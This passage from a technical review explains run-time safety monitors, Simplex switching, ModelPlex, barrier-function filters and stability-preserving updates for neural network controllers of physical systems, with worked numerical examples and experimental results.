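Phan and colleagues also tested how a monitor affects what a network learns. On the pendulum, they trained some networks on the safe commands that had replaced their own unsafe ones. Without the backup, these networks left the recoverable region in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average, while networks penalized for their unsafe commands completed all 1,000 tests of 500 steps. A network can therefore come to depend on its monitor if it never experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. This is consistent with the good results for shielded agents, because those agents still had their shields.

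*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) still favors retraining on the backup's commands, because this takes less computation and doesn't require simulating the plant.

### ModelPlex: run-time checks derived from a proof

A Simplex designer has to find a switching rule and show that it is correct. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the rule from an existing safety proof written in the same logic as the control envelopes described earlier.

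In one example, a controller must keep a water tank from overflowing by setting the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The proof shows that a tank with level x and maximum m is safe if f is at most (m − x)/ε. If a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and ε is one second, the controller may add at most 0.5 litres per second.

ModelPlex checks whether the verified model could have produced the observed behaviour, because a monitor that only checked for an overflow would react too late. A theorem prover converts this check into simple arithmetic in advance and proves the conversion correct, so the computer in the vehicle or plant only has to insert the measured values.

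The controller monitor compares each command with the rule from the proof and replaces a forbidden command with a safe default. The model monitor checks whether the plant behaves as modelled, for instance whether the new water level equals the old one plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, within a small tolerance for disturbances. By the time this check fails, the tank may already be overflowing. A prediction monitor therefore checks, before a command takes effect, that the command would be safe even if the plant deviated from the model by a limited amount. If the true flow can exceed the commanded flow by 0.1 litres per second, this monitor would lower the limit in the example from 0.5 to 0.4.

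Prebet and colleagues point out that such monitors can treat the controller as a black box. For example, the cruise-control network that broke its control envelope could have run behind a monitor without retraining, and later updates would not have required a new proof.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use the monitors during learning. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the learner may choose only commands that the controller monitor allows. They prove that if the model is accurate, every state visited during learning is safe, whichever learning algorithm is used. They tested this on a simulated car that follows another car. The results after 100,000 training steps are below.

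| Training | Starts that led to a crash | Starts from which the car fell too far behind | Starts from which it followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the car fell behind from 96 percent of the starts. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer cases of falling behind than ordinary learning, but their table shows more than five times as many. The number of starts with good results also rose, from 72 to 473. They used a basic learning algorithm and call the experiments preliminary.

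### Restricting the updates

An alternative to checking every command is to restrict which new networks may take over and when. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) starts with a plant that is stable by itself or that an ordinary controller has stabilised. A network adds a correction to the command. The controller compares each measured state with the state its plant model predicted and gives the network the difference, which is the disturbance.

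The restriction applies to the network's gain, the largest ratio of the total size of its outputs to the total size of its inputs over a whole run. Saccani and colleagues use a type of network whose gain stays below a chosen limit whatever its weights are, so training can change all the weights freely.

The loop is stable with any one of these networks, but repeated switching between them could still destabilise it, as in the earlier example with alternating weights. A new network may therefore take over only if

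G(M + 1)|x| ≤ r,

where G is the gain of the plant, M is the gain of the new network, |x| is the size of the state at that moment and r is a budget for the update. The designer chooses the budgets in advance. In the version used for the experiments, their squares must have a finite sum. All the networks' gains must also stay below a common limit.

For example, if G = 2 and r = 1, a state of size 0.1 allows a gain of up to 4, while a state of size 0.4 allows only 0.25. At 0.5 or more, no update is possible and the old network stays in control. The controller can attempt updates at regular intervals and calculate the permitted gain each time, or fix the gain and wait until the state is small enough to allow it.

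The proof considers one interval between updates at a time. The new network starts with an empty memory, and its first input is the current state. The state and the later disturbances can each grow by a factor of at most G(M + 1), so the total size of the states in the interval is at most

r + C × (total size of the disturbances),

where C is G(M + 1) for the largest permitted gain. Since the budgets and the disturbances both have finite totals over all intervals, so do the states.

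The condition does not depend on the training data or on whether training has finished. A badly trained network can control the plant poorly but can't destabilise it. With the learning rule in the small loop, by contrast, a single bad example could make the loop unsafe.

Because the total is finite, the budgets must also shrink towards zero, so later updates are possible only when the state is very close to its target. If disturbances continue forever, the state may never get that close. Another version of the theorem covers this case by requiring only that the budgets stay below some limit, but it guarantees only that the states stay bounded.

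Saccani and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, two robots passed through a narrow valley, and the controller attempted an update every 0.1 seconds. The cost combined distance from the target, control effort and closeness to obstacles. Over 50 runs, its average was 35.1 percent lower than with a network trained in advance and then fixed. With two sudden pushes that were not part of the fixed network's training, it was 40.3 percent lower. In the second simulation, a robot followed a circle between moving obstacles. The updated controller had a lower and less variable cost than both the fixed network and a planner that recomputed its commands at every step. It attempted an update every 0.05 seconds, and each update involved 100 rounds of training, so a real robot would need a computer fast enough to finish those rounds in that time.

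### Stability and collisions

A stable loop can still enter an unsafe set. If a state takes the values 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in turn and then keeps shrinking, its total size is finite, but it exceeded a safety limit of 1 at the second step. In both of Saccani and colleagues' simulations, the obstacles appear only in the cost function. Training therefore discourages collisions, but the theorem does not rule them out.

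The version with bounded states can guarantee safety if the bound is small enough. Suppose G = 2, no network has a gain above 4, the budget is always 1, and the initial state and all disturbances have size at most 0.05. The state's size is then at most 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5, which is too weak to show that it stays below 1. Such a bound also can't show that a robot avoids an obstacle between it and its target, because the obstacle lies inside the bounded region. The bounds on the tracking error of NASA's learning controllers had a similar limitation.

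The two approaches could be combined. The update condition would keep the loop stable while the network is in control, and a monitor would stop any command that leads towards an obstacle. But the monitor would change the commands whenever it intervenes, so the stability proof would have to include the backup controller.

### What intervention costs

On the rover, the backup controlled an average of 156 steps in each run where it took over, about the length of the networks' average test run. Frequent intervention can therefore cancel the advantage of a learned controller. The Neural Simplex results suggest that retraining can make interventions rare, at least in familiar surroundings.

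Abrupt switching is another problem. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the switch with a weighted average of the two commands. But the average can be unsafe. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average may lead straight into it.

Barrier filters can intervene gradually. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn an existing safe set into a barrier function and use one parameter to set how strongly the filter intervenes. They also train a faster approximation for computers with little time per step, but the safety guarantee applies only to the exact filter.

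A filter may also have no command that satisfies all its conditions, for example when a robot is approaching a wall too fast for its brakes. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear plants that show in advance whether this can happen in a given region. Even when a permitted command always exists, the filter may keep the plant in a safe state short of its goal or make it repeat the same path. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these failures.

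### When the sensors or the plant differ from the model

A monitor needs an accurate estimate of the state to work reliably. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the full state. When a sensor on their rover detects nothing, it reads its maximum range of 2 metres. Sensor faults like those on the real racing car could therefore make a wall register as open space, and the monitor could accept a command to drive into it.

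Cameras make this harder, because the rules refer to quantities such as distance and speed, which an image does not contain directly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the dependence on handcrafted state variables a major drawback of existing methods with formal guarantees. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors show only part of the state, but its monitors still need a limit on the sensor error.

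Errors in the monitor's software are easier to address. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to generate verified controllers and monitors from a verified model, and tested them on a robot. The remaining assumption is that the physical model is accurate, and the monitors check this during operation.

If the model is wrong, both the monitor and the backup can fail. Suppose damage raises the small loop's growth factor from 1.2 to 1.8 while the monitor still uses 1.2. At x = 0.9, the network outputs u = −0.2. The monitor predicts a next state of 0.88 and accepts the action, but the true next state is 1.42. The original backup would also have failed, taking the state to 1.17.

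If engineers expect growth factors from 1.2 to 1.8, the backup can use the weight of 1.5 from the earlier example, and the monitor can require a safe next state for every factor in the range. At x = 0.9, the monitor would then accept commands from −2.08 to −0.62, whereas a monitor for the factor 1.2 alone would accept commands up to −0.08. Covering the whole range therefore restricts the network more, even when the plant is undamaged.

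Damage outside the expected range makes the backup unreliable just when learning would help most. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a partial solution in which the controller keeps several plausible plant models and may take only actions that are safe under all of them. It discards a model when the model's predictions are wrong. This can restore some freedom after damage if one of the models describes the damaged plant and some action is safe under all the remaining models.

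Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when no model fits. At random moments, they moved the following car 2 units closer to the car ahead, which their model did not allow for. ModelPlex would start a fail-safe action after such a mismatch, but their learner may then choose any action, because the rules are no longer justified. With a 5 percent chance of a shift, 3 to 7 of the 12,848 starts led to a crash, depending on the length of training. In a separate comparison, the number of crashes rose from 3 at a 5 percent chance to 41 at 50 percent. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model described correctly reduced the 41 crashes to 34.
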